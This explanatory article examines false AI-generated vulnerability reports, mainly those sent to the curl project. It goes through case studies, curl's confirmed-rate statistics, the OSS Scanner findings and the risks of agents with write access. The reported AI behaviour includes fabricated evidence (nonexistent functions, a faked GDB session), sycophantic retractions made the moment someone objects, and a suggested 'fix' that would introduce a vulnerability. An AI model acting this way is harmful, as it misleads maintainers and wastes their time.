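# False vulnerability reports and bug tickets from AI coding tools: what they cost engineers and what happens when agents have write access

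## What a false vulnerability report is and how it reaches an engineer

A false vulnerability report is a claim, sent to the people who run a software project, that their code contains a security flaw it does not have. Such reports existed before AI, because people misread code and the automated checkers that programmers have used for decades sometimes flag flaws that aren't there. In the 2020s it became possible for anyone to give a program's source code to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and get a finished report within minutes. Only some of those reports describe real flaws, and an engineer has to find out which ones. When the AI tool can also file tickets, edit code or alter a running system, a mistake can lead to a change that somebody has to undo, as well as wasting the time of whoever reads the report.

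A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break one of the software's security guarantees, such as that a stranger cannot read a user's private files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* counts a flaw as a vulnerability if it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Other flaws are bugs. A false report is a report or ticket whose central claim is wrong, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Reports go to maintainers, who are responsible for a software project and are often unpaid volunteers. They use "AI slop" to mean low-quality AI-generated submissions, including both code and reports.

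### From the tool's output to a verdict

A user might run an AI tool on an open-source library (one whose code anyone may read) that opens image files for other programs. The tool reports that one function copies the image's title into a 64-byte slot of memory without checking the length. If that is right, an attacker could make an image with a very long title, overwrite the memory next to the slot, and perhaps run their own code on the victim's machine.

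The user, whom security teams call the reporter or finder, normally sends the report through a private channel. curl, a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and games consoles, takes private reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many organisations. A handful of trusted people can read curl's reports there. Someone on the receiving side acknowledges the report, which OpenSSF recommends doing within a day or two. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that his team first replied within an hour on average.

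The report then goes to triage, where someone decides whether it is true, how serious it is and who should act on it. Large projects have a security team for this, but in a project with one to five maintainers, the maintainers may do it themselves. According to GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022), the people who read the reports are often developers with no background in security. For the image library, the triager opens the source file, looks for the function, and traces which other parts of the program call it and what data they pass to it.

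If the claim survives that, an engineer tries to make the fault happen. A script or set of steps that does this on the engineer's own machine is called a reproducer, or a proof of concept if it demonstrates an attack. The engineer builds the version the reporter named, opens the image with the long title and waits for a crash. A crash is strong evidence that the claim is true, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is false, because the engineer may have the wrong version, build option or operating system. To reject the report with any confidence, the engineer has to rule those out or show from the code that the overflow cannot occur. Sometimes the reporter has stopped answering by then. OpenSSF advises sending a polite last note that says the team could not reproduce the problem and invites the reporter to reopen the matter.

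If the vulnerability is real, the team next sets its severity. curl's security team does this with the reporter, choosing from four levels (LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL). It considers, among other things, how hard the flaw is to trigger and what an attacker gains. The team cannot know how other people use the software, as the curl post *a CVE dispute* (2026) points out, so it rates the flaw without counting the harm to any particular user.

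Once a vulnerability is confirmed, it has to be fixed. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, says that the code's owner should be responsible for fixing it. The team publishes the corrected release with an advisory, a public notice of what went wrong and in which versions. A rejected report needs only an explanation, but the team has to read and test it first, and CNCF says that evaluating a single low-quality report may take hours to days.

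### Four outcomes that one label hides

There are at least four ways the maintainers of the image library could end up without a new vulnerability to fix.

The report may be an invented finding, a false report whose evidence does not exist. The reporter quotes a function named `copy_title_fast` and attaches a crash log, but the library has never contained that function and nobody saw the crash. Stenberg says in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that chatbots habitually make up function names.

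The tool may instead misread real code. The function exists and does copy the title unchecked, but its only caller rejects any title longer than 63 bytes a few lines earlier, so the overflow cannot happen. In the same talk, Stenberg mentions false alarms over `strcpy`, a standard C function that copies text without checking its length. It is dangerous in general but harmless wherever other code already limits the length, so an engineer has to read beyond the suspicious line to tell whether the bug is real.

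A report can also describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. For example, a long title might make a library stop with an error message, which is annoying but gives an attacker nothing. Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project has promised. curl's policy lists nineteen kinds of problem that the project does not normally treat as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks and most crashes that a malicious server can provoke. A company running a photo service for millions of people might well treat such a crash as a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* in October 2026 that AI tools are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters are too.

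A report can also describe a real bug that other people have already reported after running the same tool. Such a duplicate is not a false report, but someone still has to read it and confirm that it matches the earlier ones. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) cites a complaint by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that such duplicates had made the Linux kernel's security list almost unmanageable.

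Projects and researchers rarely separate fabricated reports from real bugs wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's table of possible assessments has rows for intended behaviour, a bug, a feature request and a vulnerability, but none for fabricated evidence. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports, sorts rejections under six reasons, including "incorrect claims" and "unreproducible", but none is specific to fabrication. If a project closes 80 of 100 reports as invalid, those 80 could therefore be fabrications or real bugs that were wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. The two problems also need different remedies, because requiring a working reproducer stops most fabricated reports but does not stop reports of reproducible bugs that were never vulnerabilities.

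### Three routes into the queue

In the simplest case, someone asks a chatbot to find security problems in a well-known project, gets an answer that sounds right, and pastes it into the reporting form. *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this pattern. If the person can't read the code, the maintainer is the first human to judge the claim.

A more systematic reporter runs a scanner over the whole codebase. Older scanners match the code against known dangerous patterns, or feed a program malformed input until something breaks (fuzzing). Newer ones use a language model. CNCF passes on a method in which the model lists the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities and is then prompted on each file with the words "I'm competing in a CTF, find a vulnerability" (a CTF is a hacking contest). The prompt is worded as if every file contains one, so the model must then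 write proofs of concept to separate real flaws from supposed ones. A reporter who skips that step sends the maintainers both. Scanners also produce more claims at once than a chatbot does. Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes an automated e-mail with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic.

In the last route, an AI agent files the report without a person involved. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. If it has an account on the project's tracker, it can search the code, write the report and open the ticket itself. CNCF asks reporters not to do this, reasoning that a flaw not worth the reporter's personal time is probably not worth the maintainer's either. OpenSSF, however, foresees automated disclosure, with automated fixes, for classes of flaw too widespread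 to report by hand, in its policy for flaws it finds in other people's projects. An agent that can open tickets has a modest form of write access, which is permission to change something others rely on. The term also covers permission to change a production database.

Reports from any of these routes also differ in who noticed the problem. In an AI-discovered report, an AI tool noticed it, while in an AI-assisted report, a person noticed it and used AI to help diagnose or describe it. For example, a user might report that her photos won't open. Her diagnosis may be nonsense, but the photos did fail to open. An AI-discovered report may be based only on a reading of the code, with no observed failure.

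### Why good writing stopped being a signal

Maintainers could once use a report's prose as a first filter. Somebody who could name the function, the version, the trigger and the consequence had generally spent hours in the code, because there was hardly any other way to learn them. Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* describes the old report as a compressed investigation. An agent's report is a summary produced at the end of a run, and it can leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. It has headings, an impact statement and a suggested repair whether or not anybody investigated anything. Baltes and colleagues borrow two phrases for this from earlier work on slop, "superficial competence", meaning that the text looks expert, and "asymmetric effort", meaning that it takes little of the work such a text used to take.

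Liu and colleagues found that, within the same project and quarter, reports with known or suspected AI involvement were about nine percentage points more likely than others to be highly complete, with steps, triggers and expected behaviour filled in. Of the reports they had decided, maintainers confirmed practically the same share in both groups. Complete reports still had better odds of confirmation across the whole dataset. But only 2.5% of that dataset showed any sign of AI, so the association mostly describes reports in which nobody disclosed or suspected AI involvement.

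Many maintainers now trust the reproducer instead. AI tools have become good at producing reproducers, but they also produce bad ones. CNCF has seen proofs of concept that do not compile, and others that copy some of the project's code into a separate file and attack the copy, which does not show that the application itself is vulnerable. The Eclipse Foundation wants reporters to provide the prompt, the model's name and the number of attempts, so that maintainers can tell a focused investigation from a run that continued until it produced something plausible.

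### Bounties, private reporting and CVEs

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, usually more for severe ones. It gives skilled people a reason to look, and the platforms that host bounties can do some of the initial triage. It also gives less skilled people a reason to submit reports that are unlikely to be valid. Suppose a reporter needs five minutes for each AI-written report and has one chance in a hundred of earning $1,000. Each report is then worth $10 to him on average, and he has no need to consider the hours maintainers spend on it. Baltes and colleagues argue that bounties reward people for submitting as many AI-generated reports as they can. The curl project closed its bounty in January 2026.

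Reporters send vulnerabilities in privately so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before users can install the fix. This practice is usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives its purpose as minimising the harm that vulnerable products do to society. The reporter and the project agree on a period of secrecy, called an embargo, and the longest common default is 90 days. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a HIGH-severity flaw about a week before its fix and withheld every detail until release day. Secrecy makes triage harder, because only a few people may help to check a claim and a reporter cannot see that somebody else has already sent the same one.

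A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign each entry a number, and curl is one for its own code. Companies scan their machines for software with listed CVEs, so every entry creates work outside the project. Stenberg recounts that a US power-infrastructure company asked curl to upgrade a flagged file, which another application had installed and curl's developers could not safely replace. He explains that curl cannot keep a real vulnerability out of the catalogue, however trivial, because there is an appeals process and someone else will assign the number if curl refuses. A CVE therefore shows that an authority accepted the flaw as real, but it does not measure how dangerous the flaw is.

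### What different kinds of evidence can show

When the whole exchange over a report is public, readers can see what an invented finding looks like and what it took to disprove it. They can't tell from a single case how common such findings are, and maintainers have good reason to publicise the ones that annoyed them most.

A security team records every report it receives, so it can calculate a confirmed rate, the share of reports that the project accepts as real vulnerabilities. That rate depends on both the quality of the reports and the project's standards. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl has been raising its bar for LOW-severity vulnerabilities, so a fall in its confirmed rate would not by itself mean that the reports had got worse.

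Studies of thousands of reports apply one method to many projects, but researchers can read only public trackers, not private inboxes, and can count AI use only where somebody disclosed or suspected it. Many reports also lack a verdict. Maintainers gave no clear answer on 62% of the AI-discovered reports in Liu and colleagues' data, and nobody knows how many of those were false.

Tests of AI tools avoid this, because the researchers know beforehand which pieces of code are sound. They can report a false-positive rate, the share of sound pieces that the tool wrongly flags, and precision, the share of the tool's findings that are true. The two are easy to confuse. If a tool checks 1,000 sound functions and 10 vulnerable ones, and flags 50 of the sound and 8 of the vulnerable, its false-positive rate is 5% but its precision is 14% (8 of 58). A careful reporter might then test the findings, discard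 40 of the false ones and submit the other 18. If the project accepts six as vulnerabilities and files two as plain bugs, the confirmed rate is 33% (6 of 18). Tests of the tool don't measure this last rate, because they end before a reporter screens the findings.

Estimates of the time engineers lose to false reports multiply the number of reports by the time each one takes, so an error in either figure affects the total. Times recalled from memory are less reliable than measured ones. Comparing reports before and after a rule change doesn't isolate the rule's effect if other things changed at the same time. curl ended its bounty in January 2026, and Stenberg says invented reports nearly disappeared that spring, but the models were also improving over those months. Accounts of incidents are evidence that agents with write access can cause a kind of damage, but they can't be used to estimate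 how often it happens, because hardly anyone publishes cases where an agent had the same permissions and nothing went wrong.

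## Invented reports examined one by one

Stenberg keeps a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, under his username, bagder. It had 21 entries in July 2025, when he copied it into a post called *Death by a thousand slops*, and 36 by late November. Each entry gives the title and number of a report sent to curl's bug bounty on HackerOne. curl published these reports, so anyone can read what the reporter claimed and, in several cases, the argument that followed.

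Stenberg chose the entries himself, left out others he found suspicious, and included only reports that came through HackerOne, so the list can't show how common invented findings are. "AI slop" also covers more than invented findings. One reporter complains that curl can read local files through `file://` addresses, which is their intended purpose. Another reports a flaw in a server in curl's test suite, which would matter little to users even if it were real.

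### A leak that only a chatbot knew about

In autumn 2023, curl was about to announce CVE-2023-38545, a vulnerability the team had rated HIGH. Stenberg had told the public that an announcement was coming, but the details were still secret. The day before publication, HackerOne user shelldoit (2023) filed a report titled *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet*, warning the team that the details had leaked. shelldoit had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the CVE number. Bard had described the flaw, printed the code that fixed it, and named both the commit (the recorded change to the code) and the person who made it. shelldoit marked the report critical, claimed to have easily written an exploit from this information, and told curl to remove it from the internet "ASAP!!!!"

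Bard had made up the details. It described an integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) in `curl_easy_setopt()`, the function programs use to set curl's options. Its supposed fix stores a timeout in a variable of the C type `long` and then tests whether the value is greater than `LONG_MAX`, which is never true because `LONG_MAX` is the largest value a `long` can hold. The pasted text also contains the words "Use code with caution. Learn more", apparently a caption from Bard's page.

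Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that Bard's answer mixed details from older security issues into something with no connection to reality. curl had deliberately made the code changes for those older issues public. The team spent little time on the report, partly because shelldoit said they had used Bard. The team could also compare Bard's version with the real fix, which isn't possible when somebody reports a flaw the team has never heard of.

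shelldoit seems to have reasoned that Bard could know the fix only if the fix was already on the internet. A search for the commit number would have been a simple way to test that. Naming the chatbot suggests that the user sincerely believed its answer, since somebody trying to cheat curl out of a bounty would have had good reason to hide where the details came from. The report was easy to dismiss, but it arrived at a bad moment. If the team had believed it, it might have rushed out the release.

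### A real function call and an imaginary overflow

On 28 December 2023 another user, hackers_, filed *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, which reported a flaw in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The report linked to a line in `lib/ws.c` that calls `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. To reproduce the problem, engineers were to trigger the WebSocket code with "a crafted request", supply a value too long for the buffer, and observe that the code used `strcpy` without proper checks. The report included neither the request nor the value, and its last step was to inspect the source code rather than observe a crash.

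Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first post. It was in proper English, with details and a proposed fix, and hackers_ had a decent reputation on HackerOne from earlier reports. He sent his standard acknowledgement and opened the code. Nineteen minutes later he had read it three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where and how it would happen. He asked several more times, got more hallucinations in reply, and closed the report that afternoon. He had been fairly relaxed from the start because curl's WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty didn't cover it.

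The `strcpy` call was real, but a reader commenting under Stenberg's post pointed out that the checks around it already did the job of `strncpy`, the length-limited function that hackers_ wanted curl to use. So the report began as a misreading of real code, and the inventions came when Stenberg asked for details. I don't think reports can be neatly divided into misread code and invented evidence, because this exchange contained both.

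Another reader noticed that one of the replies began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager". The triager was Stenberg, to whom hackers_ was supposedly writing, so the sentence makes more sense as a chatbot's answer to somebody who had pasted in Stenberg's question. Stenberg wrote that he didn't know for sure that a language model had produced the replies, although they showed several signs of it. Asking for clarification is the usual way to make sense of a badly written report of a real flaw, but if a model was writing the replies, each question made the problem worse by producing more text for him to check.

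The same complaint came back almost two years later. In October 2025, aybanda's *Buffer Overflow in WebSocket Handshake* reported an overflow from an unsafe `strcpy` in the same file. The reporter disclosed that AI had helped with the analysis and claimed that all of it had been verified through manual testing. The reporter also acknowledged a length check earlier in the code, which should have raised the question of whether an overflow was possible. Stenberg added the report to his list, where at least seven of the 36 entries are about `strcpy`. Closing one such report doesn't stop another person's tool from flagging the same line.

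### Larson's early warning

In December 2024 Seth Larson, security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, published his own examples of such reports and suggested how to handle them. Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, quotes his reasoning. Larson could see only a handful of projects, but because they were receiving such reports, he suspected that "this is happening on a large scale to open source projects", and he called the trend very concerning.

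Security reports are private, so a team that receives a strange one can't easily tell whether other teams are getting them too. Someone who sees reports from several projects can more easily notice a pattern. Still, a handful of projects is a small and unrepresentative sample, and Larson offered his conclusion as a suspicion.

Later accounts partly support him. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference, Brockmeier (2026) reports that after Stenberg began to complain in public, many other projects told him they had the same problem. An audience member said their project had seen a 600% increase in such reports without ever having offered a bounty. But the problem was uneven. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg recounts that HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails,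 and found that their report volumes had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Those volumes include good reports as well as bad ones, so they are only indirect evidence about AI slop.

### The debugger session that never happened

*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), the report that Stenberg said "pushed me over the limit", arrived on 4 May 2025. It claimed that a malicious server could crash curl 8.13.0 and perhaps run the attacker's code on the user's machine. HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, carries several transfers over one connection as separate streams. The malicious server would tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and that stream 7 depended on stream 3, and handling this circle would supposedly corrupt curl's memory.

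evilginx offered far more evidence than shelldoit or hackers_ had. There was a patch to turn aioquic, a Python implementation of the underlying protocol, into the malicious server. There was a script that filled streams with the letter A before creating the circle, and another that started the server and pointed curl at it. Then came instructions for GDB, a debugger that lets an engineer stop a running program and inspect its memory. The GDB output showed a crash inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. evilginx added that r15, one of the processor's small storage slots known as registers, contained `0x4141414141414141`.

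That number would impress a security engineer because 41 is the code computers use for the letter A, which implies that the server's filler had overwritten something inside curl. An attacker who can do that may be able to take control of the program. evilginx also included a rule for detecting the attack with Suricata, a network-monitoring tool.

curl's developers found that the patch did not apply to the latest versions of the Python tool. When they raised this, Purdy reports, evilginx answered questions that nobody had asked, such as "What is a Cyclic Dependency?", and explained how to apply a patch with git, the standard tool for managing changes to code. No corrected patch followed. The functions that evilginx cited did not exist in the underlying libraries, and some of the advice on hardening was for programs other than curl. The team closed the report and made it public as an example.

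The debugger output showed curl crashing inside a function that curl doesn't contain, so it could not have come from a real run of the program. Brockmeier writes that Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience the GDB session was fake.

In hindsight, the text contained clues. The GDB output appears under the heading "Expected Output", an odd label for something the reporter had seen happen. The patch identifies two versions of a file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which alternate digits and letters in a way that would be very unlikely in a real patch. A comment in the server script gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop under it opens 50. The premise was also wrong, because HTTP/3's priority scheme doesn't have the dependencies between streams that HTTP/2 allowed.

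The team can't fairly be faulted for not seeing through the report at once. Harry Sintonen, who heads curl's table of bounty earners, analysed it in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone* and found it convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert. He wrote that an expert can see the discrepancies, but finding them takes time and effort. When a maintainer objects that a function is missing, Sintonen explained, the reporter refers to an older or newer version of the component and cites a commit that doesn't exist. Functions do come and go between versions, so a conscientious engineer has to check that answer too. Stenberg said that he was a little inexperienced at the time and "wasted far too much time" on the report, but did not say how many hours.

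Sintonen believed that evilginx was doing this deliberately, expecting organisations to pay a bounty because that was cheaper than hiring an expert to investigate. He pointed to evilginx's HackerOne profile as a sign that some had paid. The reports behind those payments are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they were false. Stenberg allows for more innocent motives, and said at FOSDEM that many people believe ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask it to. Another reporter to curl accidentally left his prompt in his submission, and it ended with "and make it sound alarming". He evidently wanted to exaggerate, but that doesn't prove he knew the finding was false.

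Stenberg appears to have reused the same made-up session as an example in his talks. In October 2026, his presentation *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) included a slide headed "LIES" about a report in which the function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the GDB session and register contents were made up. His slides for the earlier FOSDEM talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* used the same wording, and Brockmeier identifies that talk's example as the HTTP/3 report. The October example is therefore very probably the May 2025 report again, so the slide doesn't show that curl was still receiving faked debugger sessions in late 2026. Later in the October presentation, Stenberg said that the slop rate was staying low.

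### A proof of concept that never called curl

Another entry on the list, "Stack Buffer Overflow in cURL Cookie Parsing Leads to RCE", dates from later in 2025. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run their own program on the victim's machine. The reporter attached a proof of concept, but it didn't use libcurl, the library that curl and other programs are built on.

After a maintainer pointed this out, the reporter agreed that the proof of concept "does not exercise libcurl and therefore does not demonstrate a cURL bug", withdrew the claim and apologised, according to a reply quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. The reporter then offered to write a program that ran curl's cookie code, and to name the exact function and line "should I find an issue". So the reporter had apparently claimed remote code execution before finding anything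 in curl that could cause it.

Faked output fails as soon as an engineer tries to reproduce it. But a self-contained program like this one can run, and could even crash convincingly, without proving anything about curl. The engineer has to read the proof of concept first and check whether it calls the software in question. This is fairly quick, and if there is no such call, the engineer can safely reject the report.

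The commenter suspected that the reporter had pasted the maintainer's objection into ChatGPT and sent back the answer. That seems plausible, though the text alone can't prove it. Stenberg complained at FOSDEM about replies that begin "Absolutely right, I'm sorry", and said that talking to someone who only relays a bot's messages "never ends well". A chatbot that retracts a claim as soon as somebody objects might also retract a true finding after a mistaken objection, so a maintainer can't treat the retraction as proof that the code is sound.

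### Signs in the prose and signs in the evidence

Maintainers first learned to recognise these reports by their style. Stenberg told Purdy that they always had friendly phrasing, perfect English and neat bullet points, and that no ordinary person writes a first draft like that. His FOSDEM slides also list Title Case, long dashes, emoji, excessive length, and follow-up replies that apologise a lot and change the subject.

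These features help show who wrote the text, but they are only weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Stenberg said in his first post on the subject that signs of AI were not an immediate red flag, because people who aren't fluent in English use such tools to express themselves. Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, told Purdy in 2025 that report quality was rising overall as AI helped researchers to write clearly. According to *ignore the slop*, by October 2026 all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate. A maintainer who still rejected reports for sounding like a chatbot would have rejected real vulnerabilities.

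Weak evidence has been a more reliable sign of an invented report. In the HTTP/3 report, the function could not be found and the patch would not apply. The cookie report's proof of concept did not involve the product. The WebSocket report showed no crash and only told the reader to notice something about the code. Another entry on Stenberg's list, *Buffer overflow in strcpy*, includes a GDB stack trace but attributes the flaw to the use of `strcpy()` "in the program", which is too vague to locate it in 180,000 lines of code.

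A reporter's answers to questions can also help show whether a report is invented. Someone who has watched a program crash can usually say which version they ran and what they typed. The heise online article *To the point of burnout* describes a humble, well-structured report to curl whose sender gave inconsistent answers when Stenberg asked about it. An honest beginner may also give confused answers, so this test is imperfect, and Stenberg is willing to go back and forth a few times to understand what somebody means.

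None of these weaknesses proves that AI was involved. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl was also receiving more "human slop", which differed from AI slop only in that the team couldn't immediately tell that an AI had made it. Authorship hardly matters for triage, because a patch that doesn't apply is useless whoever wrote it.

Stenberg can generally dismiss a report faster the worse it is, and these cases fit that rule. Bard's invented leak took little time, and the WebSocket claim took part of a day. The HTTP/3 report, which included scripts and debugger output, took longer than he thought it deserved, because each extra piece of invented evidence gives an engineer something else to disprove.

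### Findings that arrive by automated e-mail

In all of these cases, a person passed text from a chatbot to the maintainers. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, however, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities directly to curl on 5 November 2026, after a curl maintainer had enrolled the project. Each finding came with a report and a reproducer, and many also included a suggested patch.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he, not the scanner, submitted each finding as a GitHub issue, using a little scripting and a lot of manual work. He spread the submissions over several days to soften the impact on the team. An agent with permission to open issues could have filed all 45 within minutes, unless someone had set a limit on it.

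Readers can follow what happened next because curl handled the findings in public. A company would normally handle an agent's false ticket in a private tracker. If its engineers closed the ticket before it did any damage, the company would have little reason to publish an account and might prefer to keep the mistake private.

curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not even bugs. The remaining finding had the issue backwards: it described curl's correct code as the flaw and recommended an inferior replacement, which would have introduced the very vulnerability that it warned about.

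Searching for invented function names would not have caught that mistake, because the scanner was describing code that existed. A maintainer had to know which of the two behaviours was safe. Since the scanner could only send its advice by e-mail, curl's maintainers lost only some reading time. An agent with permission to change the code could have made curl less secure while recording the change as a security fix.

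## What security teams' own records show

curl makes its closed reports public and Stenberg regularly posts counts of them, so readers can follow the project's confirmed rate from 2019 to late 2026. It started at about 15%, fell below 5% in 2025 and was back at about 15% by spring 2026, when reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. Other teams have published less, and some of what they say seems to contradict curl's experience. In October 2026 Google said that most submissions to its open-source programme were invalid. In the same month, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically gone.

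### Most reports were wrong before AI slop arrived

Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports between April 2019, when the bounty opened, and October 2024, or about seven a month. The curl team had confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs, closed 311 (65%) as neither, and was still assessing one.

The post mentions AI only briefly. Stenberg attributed many of the bad reports to people hoping to earn a few easy dollars. Some ran scanners against curl's mail server or website, which the bounty didn't cover. Surprisingly many complained that the website exposed information, although the entire website is in a public code repository. He didn't consider such reports much of a problem because the team could usually dismiss them within a few minutes. He called the bounty an astounding success and a key part of keeping curl's users safe.

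Five reporters had found 44 of the 69 vulnerabilities curl had paid for. Sintonen, who later debunked the HTTP/3 report, had found 25 alone. The share of a project's reports that are confirmed therefore depends partly on whether a few experts happen to be looking at its code.

### How the confirmed rate fell in 2025

The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell before the number of reports rose. In about April 2025, Stenberg updated the totals to 520 reports, 78 vulnerabilities and 104 ordinary bugs. Subtracting the October figures leaves 43 new reports, about the same monthly pace as before, and five new vulnerabilities. The latest of those vulnerabilities had been reported 90 days earlier, and curl had no reports left to review, so three months of reports had produced none. Stenberg had marked 11 of the 520 reports as AI slop.

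curl received its 600th report in late September, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail, *Daniel's week* of 26 September 2025. It had received 80 reports in about five months, or 16 a month, more than double the earlier pace.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The sample was small. At the two reports a week he mentions, curl had received about fifty, of which roughly ten would have been slop and two or three genuine vulnerabilities. In January 2026, with a full year of reports, he put the confirmed rate since the start of 2025 at below 5%.

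Slop on that scale can explain only part of the fall. If curl had excluded every report that Stenberg recognised as slop, the July confirmed rate would have risen only from 5% to about 6%, still far below the earlier 15%, so the remaining reports had got worse too. Stenberg presumed that AI had also misled many of those reporters and that they had hidden their use of it better. He also suggested that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws, which would lower the rate even if nobody used AI.

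According to the weekly e-mails, curl received four HackerOne submissions in the week to 5 December 2025, none of which was even a bug. It received six the following week, twelve in the week before Christmas and nine in the week after that. The team confirmed two of the 31.

During those same weeks, however, curl built up a queue of five vulnerabilities to announce in January. At least one arrived by e-mail, so the HackerOne figures don't include it. AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities in the queue on 12 December. So AI was producing some of curl's best reports in the same month the team was complaining about slop.

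### The rate recovered, and the volume kept growing

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions fell, but *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 warned that it was too early to tell whether this would last, and noted that slop had already turned up in the new inbox. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem for curl, that the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15–16%, and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

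After curl took July off from vulnerability reports, the team expected a backlog to arrive all at once. The first report came within 30 minutes of reopening, but only seven came that week, and *Daniel's week* for August 2026 lists one of them as confirmed. The following week brought a new case of AI slop, from a researcher who seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI". By 5 September the team had an extensive queue again, and in October curl was preparing to announce 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, compared with 73 in the first five and a half years of its bounty.

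| Period | Reports received | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477, about 7 a month | 15% | 19% | no figure |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 43, about 7 a month | 12% | 28% | 11 reports since 2019 |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | no figure | about 20% |
| Four weeks in December 2025 | 31 on HackerOne | 2 reports (6%) | no figure | at least 2 reports |
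| March to May 2026 | double the 2025 rate, then more than 1 a day | 15–16% in April | higher than before | "not a problem anymore" |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 report | no figure | 1 report the next week |
| 2026 before November, average | no figure | above 11% | about 43% | "practically gone" since spring |
| OSS Scanner e-mail, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | no figure |

In his October slides, Stenberg charted the September figures for slop, bugs and confirmed vulnerabilities, and described the reports as high quality in large volumes. The 43% figure for ordinary bugs comes from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, where he used it to show how unusual the scanner's 80% was.

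Combining the 2026 figures gives about 15 vulnerabilities, 43 ordinary bugs and 42 reports of neither in every 100 reports. This is a rough estimate because the first two numbers come from different months. Up to 2024, there were 15 vulnerabilities, 19 ordinary bugs and 65 reports of neither. The share of reports that pointed to something worth fixing therefore rose from about 34% to 58%, but the share that described vulnerabilities hardly changed.

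Invented findings had nearly disappeared, but curl was rejecting more than twice as many reports with nothing to fix as it had before the slop began. Back then it received seven reports a month, of which 65%, or about five, were neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Now it was receiving thirty a month, of which 42%, or about thirteen, were neither.

Those reports aren't necessarily careless. Reporters often find that curl does something strange, and a maintainer then points out that the documentation describes or warns about it. According to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, several recent reports had really uncovered unclear documentation. An engineer may need longer to answer a report like that than one about a function that doesn't exist.

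### Linux and the problem of duplicates

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went through a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, said in March 2026 that real reports had replaced slop. Curl's reports improved the same month.

That timing suggests a cause that affected both projects, probably better AI tools, since ending curl's bounty can't have improved the reports that other people sent to Linux. When a reader on social media asked what curl had changed, Stenberg apparently replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

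Stenberg also asked other projects on the social network Mastodon whether they had noticed the same trend. He named 27 that had, including Linux, Firefox, Python, Ruby and the network analyser Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific. People who recognised his description had more reason to answer than people who didn't, so the poll shows that curl wasn't alone but not what share of projects had noticed the trend.

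The real reports soon caused trouble for Linux too. Torvalds complained about duplicates on the kernel's security list in May, two months after Kroah-Hartman described the improvement. At curl, Stenberg has noticed duplicates that match in such detail that he doesn't think separate human authors could have written them.

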